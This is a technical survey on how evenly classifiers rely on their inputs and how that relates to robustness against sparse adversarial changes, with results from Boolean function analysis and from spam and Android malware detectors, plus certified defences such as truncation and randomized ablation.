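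Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a version of this for a classifier as a whole. If one collection of input values guarantees one class and another guarantees a different class, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise a case could contain both and would belong to two classes. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, built on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. They showed that, for a single case, the minimal overturning sets are exactly the minimal sets that share an input with every sufficient set, and vice versa. It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) spells out, that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal overturning set, so an attacker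 who wants to make no unnecessary changes can ignore every input that is in no minimal sufficient set.

The 2019 paper works through a textbook classifier that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. It predicts waiting in two situations:

- the restaurant has some customers, and the estimated wait isn't over 60 minutes;
- it is the weekend, prices aren't in the top band, and the estimated wait isn't over 60 minutes.

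On a cheap weekend evening with some customers and a short wait, both rules apply, so the decision has two sufficient sets. But the estimated wait is in both, and raising it above 60 minutes is enough to overturn the decision. An attacker who can't change the estimate must change two other inputs, the number of customers and either the day or the price.

Two sufficient sets protect a decision against any single change only if they have no input in common. If a decision has r sufficient sets and no two overlap, changing one input can damage only one set, so the decision survives any r − 1 changes. This redundancy guarantees robustness, but robustness doesn't always require sets that don't overlap. In a majority vote where all 21 inputs are yes, the smallest sufficient sets have 11 members, so any two of them overlap. The decision still survives any ten flips, because an attacker must flip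 11 inputs to change at least one in every set of 11. The exact measure of robustness is the size of the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one member of every sufficient set. Computing it can take far longer than computing a gradient, since finding such a smallest set is NP-hard and a classifier can have exponentially many sufficient sets.

### Alarms

Redundancy is at its purest in a system of n alarms, any one of which is enough for a yes. Let x_i be 1 if alarm i is on and 0 if it is off, and let the score be

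f(x) = 1 − (1 − x_1)·(1 − x_2)· … ·(1 − x_n),

with a threshold of one half. When all n alarms are on, each of them is a sufficient set by itself. The decision survives the removal of any n − 1 alarms, and only the removal of all n overturns it.

With two or more alarms, the attributions follow the same pattern as in the earlier example with a spare input. The gradient, gradient times input and single removal are all 0, because the other alarms keep the score at 1. With an all-off baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each alarm 1/n. For integrated gradients, this is the average of (1 − α)^(n−1) over the path.

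When all n alarms are off, switching on any one of them changes the decision. The gradient is 1 for every alarm, so it is perfectly even at the point where the classifier is most fragile. The only sufficient set contains all n inputs, so the "no" decision relies on every input, and an attacker can overturn it by changing any one of them.

In a third case, integrated gradients and the Shapley value also fail to show how much the score depends on a single input. Suppose the system outputs yes only if all n alarms are on, so the score is x_1·x_2·…·x_n, and all of them are on. Turning off any one alarm would take the score from 1 to 0, but both methods give each alarm only 1/n. Integrated gradients gives the average of α^(n−1) over the path, which is again 1/n. The Shapley value is 1/n because the last alarm added gets all the credit, and each alarm is equally likely to be last.

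| System and case | Changes survived | Gradient | Single removal | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough, all on | n − 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/n | 1/n |
| One alarm is enough, all off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All alarms are necessary, all on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

The first and last rows have identical integrated gradients and Shapley values, and both decisions spread their reliance evenly over n inputs. Yet one decision survives n − 1 changes because any single input is enough to support it, while the other survives none because it needs every input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues report a strong correlation between minimal overturning sets and the attributions of SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values. This correlation can help an attacker find the inputs that matter, but the table shows that Shapley values alone don't determine how many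 changes are needed to overturn a decision.

Other systems fall between these two. If a system outputs yes when at least t of its n alarms are on, its answer withstands n − t removals when all alarms are on and t − 1 additions when all are off. These two numbers always add up to n − 1, so changing t only moves protection from one class to the other. They are equal under majority vote, where t = (n + 1)/2, and each is k when n = 2k + 1. Whether equal protection is desirable depends on the attacker. If nobody gains from setting off a false alarm, a designer may prefer t = 1.

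A trained network can keep its answer as long as any one of several inputs has a particular value. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained small ReLU networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 5 and 6, in images whose pixels were either black or white. For one picture of a 5, they chose a patch of 20 pixels that looked crucial and held the rest of the picture fixed. They then computed every combination of values within the patch that was sufficient to keep the answer and every combination that overturned it. Any single black pixel in the patch was enough to keep the answer at 5, and the network switched to 6 only if all 20 were white. For a picture of a 6, any single white pixel in a patch of seven was enough to keep the answer at 6, and the network switched to 5 only if all seven were black. These results hold only while the pixels outside the patch stay fixed, so an attacker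 who can change the whole picture might need fewer changes.

### How thin can reliance be on average?

A classifier might also spread its reliance across cases, so that no single input matters in many of them. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial began the mathematical study of this in 1985, and much of that work treats the inputs as voters and the classifier as the voting rule.

For a yes-or-no function of n bits, the influence of input i is the probability, over uniformly random inputs, that flipping input i alone changes the output:

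Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)].

An input's influence is the effect of flipping it alone, averaged over every possible combination of inputs. A function that copies input 1 gives that input an influence of 1 and all the others an influence of 0. In a majority vote with an odd number of inputs, n, flipping one vote changes the result only if the others split evenly. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives the probability of an even split as about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.79% for 10,241 inputs.

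If the function is balanced, meaning that it outputs yes for half of all possible combinations of inputs, the influences add up to at least 1, so some input has an influence of at least 1/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial improved this bound in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), proving that some input always has an influence of at least a constant times log n / n. The tribes function, which Ben-Or and Linial had already constructed, shows that the new bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

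Tribes divides the inputs into small groups and outputs yes if every input in at least one group is on. With 1,024 groups of ten, there are 10,240 inputs. If the inputs are random, each group is all on with probability 1/1,024, so on average one group is, and the function outputs yes about 63% of the time. Flipping an input changes the output only if the nine others in its group are on and no other group is all on. This has a probability of about (1/512) × 0.37, or 0.07%, which is an eleventh of an input's influence in a majority vote of the same size.

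By this measure, tribes spreads its reliance far more thinly than majority does, yet it is far easier to attack. In 37% of random cases, no group is unanimous, but about ten groups are typically one input short of unanimity, so an attacker can almost always change the output from no to yes with one flip. In another 37%, exactly one group is unanimous, and flipping any of its members changes the output from yes to no. One well-chosen flip therefore overturns about 74% of random cases in tribes, compared with only 1.6% in majority.

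The reason is that influence measures how often each input is decisive, but not whether inputs are decisive in the same cases. In a majority vote, about 5,000 inputs are decisive together, but only in the rare cases that are nearly tied. In tribes, most cases have about ten decisive inputs. An attacker needs only one decisive input, so concentrating decisive inputs in a few cases improves robustness more than keeping each input's influence low.

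With a larger budget, the attacker can choose a fixed set of inputs before seeing the case and control them all. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) notes that in tribes, ten inputs are enough to force a yes in every case. In a majority vote, swaying most random cases takes on the order of √n inputs, since random votes rarely split more unevenly than that. Kahn and colleagues applied their theorem repeatedly, adding an influential input to the set each time, and found that for any balanced function, some set only slightly larger than n/log n forces the output in nearly every case. According to *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025), Miklós Ajtai and Linial constructed a function that resists sets of order n/log² n, much larger than those majority resists. Up to that size, they write in *The influence of large coalitions*, a set's influence need not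 exceed its share of all inputs by more than a constant factor.

For a classifier on random bits, the theorem of Kahn and colleagues sets a minimum for the largest influence, but this minimum shrinks toward zero as inputs are added, so the theorem allows reliance to be spread very thinly. It also implies that, for any fixed percentage, however small, no balanced classifier with enough inputs can withstand an attacker who controls that percentage of them.

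### Classifiers that read few inputs

The minimum is much higher for a classifier that reaches each decision after looking at only a few inputs. A decision tree, for example, reads one input, uses its value to choose the next, and stops when it can decide. A tree that reads at most d inputs per case may read different ones in different cases and so depend on nearly 2^d inputs overall, which could make its reliance seem thinly spread.

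O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, show that it can't be. Write δ_i for the probability that the tree reads input i on a random case. With outputs of +1 and −1, so that a balanced function has variance 1, they prove that

Var(f) ≤ Σ δ_i·Inf_i(f).

The proof takes two independent random cases, x and y, and runs the tree on x. It then forms a third case with x's values on the inputs the tree read and y's values elsewhere, so the tree gives it the same answer as x. Replacing the inputs the tree read with y's values, one at a time in the order they were read, turns this case into y. If x and y get different answers, at least one replacement must have changed the answer. The tree reads input i with probability δ_i. When it does, the replacement is equivalent to redrawing one input of a random case, which changes the answer with probability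 Inf_i/2. Since x and y get different answers with probability Var(f)/2, summing over the inputs gives the inequality.

The δ_i add up to the average number of inputs read, so a balanced function's largest influence is at least 1 divided by that average, and therefore at least 1/d. The best earlier bound was of order d/2^d. For a tree that reads 20 inputs per case, the guaranteed largest influence rises from about 0.002%, ignoring constants, to 5%. The influences of that tree's 20 most influential inputs add up to at least 1, however many other inputs the tree can reach.

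A classifier whose every decision has a short justification of this kind must therefore rely noticeably on at least one input. To rely only slightly on each input, a classifier must read many of them, as majority and tribes do.

### Graded scores

Most classifiers compute a graded score before they decide. Suppose this score always lies between 0 and 1 and is a polynomial in n yes-or-no inputs. Its degree d is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. A linear score has degree 1, and a score that also includes products of two inputs has degree 2. For a graded score, the influence of an input is the average squared change in the score when that input flips, taken over all cases.

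Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some input always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the score. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved this in November 2026 with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) gives the bound for constant variance as about 1/d^6, which doesn't depend on the number of inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares the score to a dial wired to switches, where one of the switches moves the dial by a guaranteed amount on average, however many switches there are.

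The case of degree 1 shows why. A linear score has the form ½ + Σ a_i·x_i, where each x_i is +1 or −1. It stays between 0 and 1 only if Σ |a_i| is at most ½. Its variance over random inputs is Σ a_i², which is at most the largest |a_i| times Σ |a_i|. The largest |a_i| is therefore at least twice the variance, so a bounded linear score that varies a lot must rely heavily on at least one input. With 100 equal coefficients of 0.005, the random contributions mostly cancel, so the score has a standard deviation of only 0.05 and rarely leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

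Without limits on the score, its variance can stay fixed while each input's effect shrinks. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* gives the example of Σ x_i/√n, which has variance 1 for any n. Putting a threshold on that sum restores the limits and yields the majority vote, but the result has a high degree. Even with three inputs, O'Donnell's formula for majority, ½x_1 + ½x_2 + ½x_3 − ½x_1·x_2·x_3, has degree 3. For yes-or-no outputs, O'Donnell and colleagues had already derived a bound of order 1/d^4 in 2005. The new theorem extends this kind of guarantee to scores that take values in between.

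Aaronson and Ambainis wanted the result for quantum computing. The probability that a quantum computer outputs yes after T queries to its inputs is a polynomial of degree at most 2T, and they had shown that an ordinary computer could estimate this probability if the conjecture held. The ordinary computer reads the most influential input, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until no influential input remains and the polynomial is nearly constant. The number of inputs it reads is at most a fixed power of T.

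The same procedure applies to a classifier with a low-degree score. On most random cases, someone could predict the score closely from a few inputs, chosen one after another, even if the formula contains a million. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that relies on a fractional version of certificates, which is computer scientists' term for sufficient sets. But a deep network can compute high-degree functions, such as majority, and the theorem guarantees very little for those.

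### Real data are not random bits

All of these bounds on influence assume independent inputs, but real inputs have many correlations. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, and certain words often occur together. The decision-tree bound does allow some inputs to be on more often than others, which helps with words that occur in few emails.

Correlation between inputs can remove the minimum altogether. Suppose that a majority vote has 1,001 inputs, and that in real cases 901 of them always agree on the right answer. Each decision then survives 400 flips, so no single flip changes a decision, and every input's influence on the real data is 0. On uniformly random bits, the same vote gives each input an influence of 2.5%, and ten flips are enough to overturn almost half of the decisions. The bounds come mostly from random cases that are near-ties, and this data set has none.

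Correlation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of 1,001 equally weighted inputs. If 500 of them are always on in the real data and another 500 are always off, the remaining input determines every output, so its influence is 1.

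## Do spam and malware detectors bear this out?

Spam filters gave the claim its first tests on real data. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, started from inputs that disappear. A word such as "hurricane" may be a good sign of spam one month and absent the next, and a camera may lose a few pixels. They trained linear classifiers against an imagined opponent who sets K inputs of each case to zero and picks the K that do the most damage. The hinge loss on a case then becomes

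max(1 − y·f(x) + s, 0),

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the margin. The method, FDROP, therefore penalizes exactly what the opponent exploits. It doesn't ask for even weights as such. Globerson and Roweis thought that the usual penalties for spreading weight were too generic to give robustness suited to a particular task.

In a synthetic test, one of 20 inputs was far more informative than the rest. A standard support vector machine made more errors as this input became more likely to be missing, while FDROP's error stayed roughly constant. With only 50 training emails, FDROP also made fewer errors than the standard machine on two spam collections. On one, it did better even before any words were deleted, so part of its advantage may have come from less overfitting. On the other, which had 185 words, the advantage was gone after about 20 deletions, when both classifiers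 did no better than always guessing the more common class. The tests on handwritten digits deleted pixels at random, which is much milder than the worst-case deletions FDROP trains for.

A linear spam filter gives its largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and spammers can often guess which words those are. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) therefore proposed keeping the weights as even as possible, so that a spammer has to alter more words. One of their methods trains several classifiers, each on a random subset of the words, and averages their weights. Classifiers whose subsets leave out the strongest words give more weight to the others.

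Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, noticed that this was nearly the same as the random subspace method, an established technique. They compared it with bagging, which gives each classifier a random resample of the training emails instead of a subset of the words. The filters learned from 20,000 emails and used 20,000 words. The attacker knew every weight and changed the most damaging words first.

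On a reversed Gini scale where 1 is perfectly even, bagging raised the evenness of a support vector machine's weights from 0.23 to between 0.25 and 0.27. It always made the spam filter harder to fool and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered mail. Random subspaces raised evenness to as much as 0.25 but never made the support vector machine more robust. With logistic regression, both methods usually improved evenness and robustness together.

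An attacker who knew all the weights of the logistic regression filter needed to change fewer than 20 words to cause a given loss of performance. To cause the same loss, an attacker with partial knowledge had to change more than 60 words, and one who chose words in random order had to change more than 400.

SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, gave a more mixed result. It adds up the weighted results of several hundred yes-or-no tests, and its developers adjust the learned weights by hand to make them more robust. The hand-tuned weights had an evenness of 0.60, compared with 0.20 for logistic regression and 0.15 for a support vector machine on the same tests. They performed slightly worse on unaltered mail but were much more robust against an attacker with full knowledge. But random subspaces, whose evenness never exceeded 0.43, matched and sometimes beat them under strong attacks. When the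 attacker changed tests in random order, the uneven learned weights were more robust than the hand-tuned ones, probably because random changes seldom affect the few tests on which an uneven filter depends, whereas every change matters to an evenly weighted filter.

### Five penalties, and an attacker who can only add

Averaging makes weights more even as a side effect. Demontis and colleagues instead penalized the l_infinity norm of the weights, which in theory corresponds to a sparse attack. They compared five support vector machines that differed only in their penalty.

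| Machine | Penalty on the weights | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | squared l_2 norm | small weights, few exactly zero |
| Infinity-norm | l_infinity norm | weights of similar absolute value |
| 1-norm | l_1 norm | many weights exactly zero |
| Elastic-net | mixture of l_1 and squared l_2 | an adjustable number of zeros |
| Octagonal | mixture of l_1 and l_infinity | some zeros, with the largest weights held down |

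The octagonal penalty, which was new, is (1 − ρ)·‖w‖_1 + ρ·‖w‖_∞. In two dimensions, the weights for which it is at most 1 form an octagon. Raising ρ makes the classifier more secure but leaves fewer weights at zero. Zero weights are useful on a phone or an embedded device because the classifier can skip the corresponding inputs.

The spam data had 200 yes-or-no inputs, and the attacker could flip any of them. The malware data described PDF files by how often each of 114 keywords occurs. Removing a keyword can break the file, so the attacker could only add them. Each experiment used 500 cases for training and another 500 for testing, and was repeated five times.

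The infinity-norm machine lost performance most slowly on both data sets. This agrees with the theory, although the settings favored even weights because Demontis and colleagues tuned each machine for a combination of accuracy, evenness and the number of zero weights. They also altered a handwritten 9 until the machines classified it as an 8. The infinity-norm and octagonal machines resisted sparse changes better, while the standard and elastic-net machines resisted dense l_2 changes better.

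On the PDF files, the octagonal machine had a lower evenness ratio than the standard machine but was still harder to fool. Demontis and colleagues say this is because the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. The ratio covers all the weights, but such an attacker can use only keywords with negative weights, which suggest a harmless file.

A small example shows that evenness and robustness can differ widely. Two detectors each have five yes-or-no inputs and a threshold of 0. The first two inputs suggest malware, and the other three suggest a harmless file. A malicious file has only the first two.

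| Weights | Evenness ratio | Score of the file | After adding the other three | After removing only the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, −1, −1, −1) | 0.33 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2, −2) | 1.00 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The uneven detector withstands every addition, but the perfectly even one doesn't. If the attacker can also remove inputs, a single removal can cut the uneven detector's score by six sevenths and the even one's by half.

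Demontis and colleagues consider the mismatch negligible because the ratio still helped them choose good settings. That is reasonable for tuning, but the mismatch is a problem when judging a finished detector, because the ratio counts large positive weights that this attacker can't exploit.

### A cap on every weight

Most later tests use Android malware. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) studies Drebin, a detector that examines an app without running it. Drebin has one yes-or-no input for each feature an app may contain, such as a permission, a call to a system function or a network address. It adds up the weights of the features present. An attacker can usually add features safely by inserting code that never runs, but removing one can stop the malware from working.

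Their Sec-SVM is Drebin's support vector machine with the added constraint that every weight must lie between a lower and an upper limit. This has essentially the same effect as an additional l_infinity penalty, and a designer can set stricter limits for features that are easier to manipulate. An attacker who changes one feature can lower the score by no more than the limit allows. In the experiments, the largest absolute weight averaged 0.5 in Sec-SVM and about 2.5 in the standard SVM.

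The data contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, and each training set had 30,000 apps. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker who knew the standard detector lowered its detection rate to 60% by changing two features. Lowering Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60% took changes to 15 features. The paper calls this a tenfold improvement, though the increase is 7.5-fold.

On unmodified apps, an averaged ensemble of the kind that Kolcz and Teo proposed did best, detecting more than 96% of the malware, and Sec-SVM did only slightly worse than the standard machine. That difference may be small partly because the designers, when choosing the limits, counted accuracy under attack only a hundredth as much as detection on unmodified apps. A version of Sec-SVM that used only features declared in the app's manifest, which the attacker can't remove, detected significantly less malware.

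This is good evidence that capping weights helps against sparse attacks. It is weaker evidence that evenness itself helps, because the cap both makes the largest weight five times smaller and evens out the others. No weighting helps after enough changes, because a malicious app then has almost the same features as a harmless one, and no classifier that sees only those features can tell them apart.

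### Does even attribution predict robustness?

Melis and colleagues tested whether a designer could pick the most robust detector by its attribution alone. They used the Drebin apps, which date from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract data set, which has 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained four linear detectors (a standard support vector machine, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression) and SVM-RBF, a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary. The attacker knew the detector and could only add features.

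For 100 malicious apps from each data set, they compared each app's robustness, averaged over attack budgets, with how evenly its attribution was spread. The table gives the rank correlations for integrated gradients with an empty app as the baseline. For the four linear detectors, gradient times input gives the same attributions.

| Detector | Drebin, reversed Gini index | Drebin, evenness ratio | Tesseract, reversed Gini index | Tesseract, evenness ratio |
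|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| SVM-RBF | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

On the Drebin apps, every p-value is below 0.00001, so the results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Gradient times input gives similar results for SVM-RBF. The correlation is 0.94 on Drebin for the reversed Gini index and 0.56 on Tesseract for the evenness ratio, both with p-values below 0.00001.

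The newer Tesseract apps show a weaker pattern. Melis and colleagues write that all the p-values are below 0.01, but their table only puts two of them, for the evenness ratio with ridge regression and with the linear support vector machine, below 0.1. Even that looks wrong for ridge regression, because a correlation of 0.08 among 100 apps has a p-value of about 0.4, which is no evidence of a relationship.

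The plain gradient did badly. A linear detector's gradient is the same for every app, so its evenness can't vary with robustness and the correlation is undefined. Only SVM-RBF has a defined correlation, and it differs between datasets. For the reversed Gini index, the Pearson correlation was 0.04 on Drebin (p = 0.71) and −0.78 on Tesseract (p < 0.00001), where apps with more even gradients tended to be easier to disguise. The gradient also gives attribution to features that the app doesn't contain, which are the vast majority.

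Yet an attacker who can only add features must use the ones an app lacks. Gradient times input and integrated gradients give these missing features zero attribution on the unmodified app, which makes the correlations for linear detectors hard to interpret. Adding a particular feature lowers a linear score by the same amount in every app that lacks it. So for a given linear detector, one app is harder to disguise than another only because it starts with a higher score or already contains some of the features the attacker would add.

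Evenness can predict robustness in these cases only by tracking one of those two things. An app with many moderately suspicious features may well have an even attribution and a high starting score. The detector already computes that score, which might predict robustness just as well. The reported correlations don't separate evenness from the starting score.

Melis and colleagues illustrate their result with two malicious apps. One is from the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and the other is from the Plankton family.

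| App | Detector | Reversed Gini index | Evenness ratio | Added features needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | SVM-RBF | 0.46 | 0.22 | fewer than 31 |
| FakeInstaller | Sec-SVM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 31 |
| Plankton | SVM-RBF | 0.61 | 0.26 | 31 |
| Plankton | Sec-SVM | 0.63 | 0.53 | 39 |

For FakeInstaller, SVM-RBF assigns 10% of the attribution to the permission to send text messages, and its tenth-largest share is 3.5%. Under Sec-SVM, the ten largest shares are all between 3.4% and 3.5%. For each of the two apps, the detector with the more even attribution is harder to evade.

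Across apps, however, more even attribution does not always go with more additions. Under Sec-SVM, FakeInstaller has the more even attribution by both measures, but Plankton needs eight more additions. SVM-RBF on Plankton needs as many additions as Sec-SVM on FakeInstaller, though its evenness ratio is well under half as large.

The size of the apps may partly explain this. Melis and colleagues say they count 1,000 attributions per app, but their printed ratios and shares fit only if they counted about 43 for FakeInstaller and 204 for Plankton, presumably the number of features in each. An app with 204 features can have a high score even if its attribution is somewhat uneven.

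The evidence is weakest for comparisons of whole detectors, which a designer needs when choosing between them. Melis and colleagues compared the average evenness of each detector's attributions with its average detection rate when the attacker adds between 1 and 50 features. Evenness again correlated with robustness for integrated gradients and gradient times input, but hardly for the plain gradient. However, the comparison includes only five detectors, and one of them, Sec-SVM, has even weights because its designers capped them to make it robust. Sec-SVM took more than 20 additions on average to fool, and one detector far from the rest can produce a strong correlation even if the other four show no pattern.

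### Robustness to additions without even weights

More recent attacks also cast doubt on how the earlier studies measured an attacker's effort. Counting features makes sense if the attacker has to add each one separately, but attackers can also transplant code from a harmless app, and one transplant can add many features. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used such transplants to evade seven Android detectors with an average success rate of 78.8%, although the attacker saw only the target's verdicts. The ELSA-RAMD benchmark, described in *DeepTrust* (2025), has separate tracks for attacks on the list of features and attacks that modify working apps. A detector that makes an attacker add 30 features may do well against the first kind of attack and still be evaded with a few transplants.

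A detector can also withstand added features without spreading its attribution evenly. For example, it could flag every app with permission to send text messages and ignore everything else. All its attribution would be on one input, yet no added feature could get a flagged app past it. The minimum of 2k + 1 inputs doesn't apply here because that result assumes an attacker who can both add and remove features.

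Such a detector is monotone, meaning that adding features never lowers its score. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a proof that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for robustness to added features. But it usually makes a detector less accurate, because the detector can't treat any feature as a sign that an app is harmless. An earlier monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate.

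Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, avoids most of this drawback. It turns each feature of an app into a vector of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them, and the final stage never lowers the score when a maximum rises. Each maximum can come from a single feature, so the design doesn't require many features to share the evidence.

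MalSets was tested on Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play, with a test period of 30 months. None of the five families of attacks evaded it, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Under attack, it also had the highest F1 score of all the detectors compared. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

The guarantee covers only additions, and Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation out of their threat model. An attacker who could hide the request to send text messages would defeat the one-input detector with a single change. The argument for relying on several features still applies against that attacker.

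## How do defences with guarantees limit what each input can do?

Capping the weights protects a malware detector because each of its inputs is either present or absent, so a cap on the weight also limits the damage from one change. If an input can take any value, capping its weight isn't enough. Suppose a linear classifier adds up a million sensor readings, each with a weight of one millionth. An attacker who controls one sensor can report minus one trillion, which lowers the score by a million. One change can therefore overturn any decision, even though all the weights are equal.

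*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) reports that every linear classifier has an error of one half under such an attack, the same as guessing. The error is actually higher, because the attacker can force a wrong answer on every case if even one weight isn't zero. A defence therefore has to cap each input's weight and also the effect of its value.

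### Discarding the most extreme contributions

The truncation defence multiplies each input by its weight to get its contribution. It then discards the r largest and r smallest contributions, where r is the number of inputs the attacker may change, and adds up the rest.

Take seven inputs, a threshold of 0 and r = 1. The attacker changes the largest contribution from 3 to −1,000.

| | Contributions | Ordinary sum | Truncated sum |
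|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 7 | 5 |
| After the attack | 2, 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1,000 | −996 | 2 |

After the attack, truncation discards the −1,000 and one of the 2s, and the score stays positive. In general, the attacker's best move is to make the r largest contributions the lowest. Truncation then discards these and the r largest of the others, leaving the original total minus its 2r largest contributions. The decision survives any r changes exactly when this remainder is positive. In the example, the remainder is 7 − 3 − 2 = 2. With r = 2, it would be 7 − 3 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the attacker could change the decision.

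If all contributions are equal and positive, 2r + 1 of them are enough, the same minimum as for yes-or-no inputs. A few much larger contributions neither weaken nor strengthen the guarantee. Some attribution methods also miss them. Gradient times input assigns zero to the contribution of 3, the strongest evidence in the example, because a small change to a discarded input doesn't affect the truncated sum.

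Delgosha and colleagues also write that every piecewise linear classifier, including ReLU networks, fails against sparse attacks. But the truncated sum is piecewise linear. A ReLU network can compute it, because sorting only requires picking the larger of two numbers, and the larger of a and b is b + max(a − b, 0).

Delgosha and colleagues analyze how well truncation can work for two classes whose inputs have opposite averages and Gaussian noise. Their algorithm first drops any inputs that would do more harm than good under attack, then truncates. If the noise is independent across inputs, the algorithm's error approaches, as the number of inputs grows, the lowest that any classifier can achieve. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends this result to other kinds of noise, and *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines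 truncation with adversarial training.

In some of these settings, there is a sharp threshold for the number of inputs the attacker can change. The attacker has no effect in the limit below this threshold, and no classifier does better than guessing above it. With d equally informative inputs whose combined evidence stays fixed, the threshold is of order √d. For example, suppose each of 10,000 inputs follows a bell curve centred 0.01 standard deviations above zero in one class and 0.01 below in the other. The two curves differ in only 0.8% of their area, so an attacker can make a case from one class look like a typical case from the other by changing about 80 inputs. The guarantee for truncation is much weaker at this size, because the published upper bound on the error is already above one half when the attacker changes a single input.

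### Voting on random fragments

A deep network doesn't produce a list of contributions that a designer could sort, so Levine and Feizi (2019) limit each pixel's effect by hiding most of the image. Their method, from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of d and replaces the rest with a special value that means "no information". A network trained on such images labels the result. The method repeats this for thousands of random choices and returns the most common label.

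Changing r pixels can't affect a copy that contains none of them, because that copy is the same before and after the attack. Of the C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels, C(d − r, k) avoid all the changed ones. The attacker can therefore touch only a share

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k)

of the copies, and no label's share of the vote can move by more than Δ. If the correct label has more than ½ + Δ of the vote, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

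For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the best setting kept 45 pixels. One changed pixel appears in 45/784, or 5.7%, of the copies. The share of copies that avoid eight changed pixels is

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622,

so Δ is 0.378, and the correct label needs more than 87.8% of the vote. Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from 10,000 copies and use a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence, so the observed share has to be about half a percentage point higher. At least half of the test digits met this condition. The median certified robustness was therefore eight pixels, counting misclassified digits as failures, and accuracy on unaltered digits was 96.7%.

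Keeping fewer pixels in each copy means an attacker can affect fewer copies, but it also makes each copy harder to classify correctly. With 45 pixels, the method can't certify 12 changes even if every copy gets the correct label, because 12 changed pixels affect 51% of the copies. With five pixels, the limit rises to about 100 changes, but accuracy drops to 32%. With 100 pixels, accuracy is 98.8%, but the median guarantee covers only four changed pixels.

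The guarantee is a lower bound on robustness. When Levine and Feizi attacked 275 digits, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, so the defense may well withstand more changed pixels than the guarantee covers. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels. The median guarantee was 16 pixels, and accuracy was 61%, compared with 76% for an undefended network.

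Voting on fragments also makes it easier to find the changed inputs. An attacker can change the winner only by changing votes, and only the votes of fragments that contain a changed input can change. The changed inputs therefore tend to gain attribution. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses this to prove that at least a certain number of the changed inputs will be among those its attribution method ranks highest.

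### One voter for each input

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduces feature partition aggregation, which divides the inputs into sets that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each set and takes a vote. Changing one input can therefore change at most one vote, whereas in randomized ablation each pixel can affect many votes. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the two leading labels by at most two, so the decision stays the same as long as the number of changed inputs is at most half the gap, with a small adjustment for ties.

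Suppose 115 models vote on a photograph, with 60 votes for "ship", 29 for "airplane" and 26 for other labels. "Ship" leads by 31 votes, so the decision survives 15 changed votes. If 15 models switch from "ship" to "airplane", "ship" still wins 45 to 44, but one more switch makes "airplane" the winner.

This guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling. It also covers tampering with the training data, because only one model uses a given input, in training or in use. In a refinement, every model votes in a run-off between the two leading labels, so models that first voted for other labels also affect the result. This raised the median guarantee on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13.

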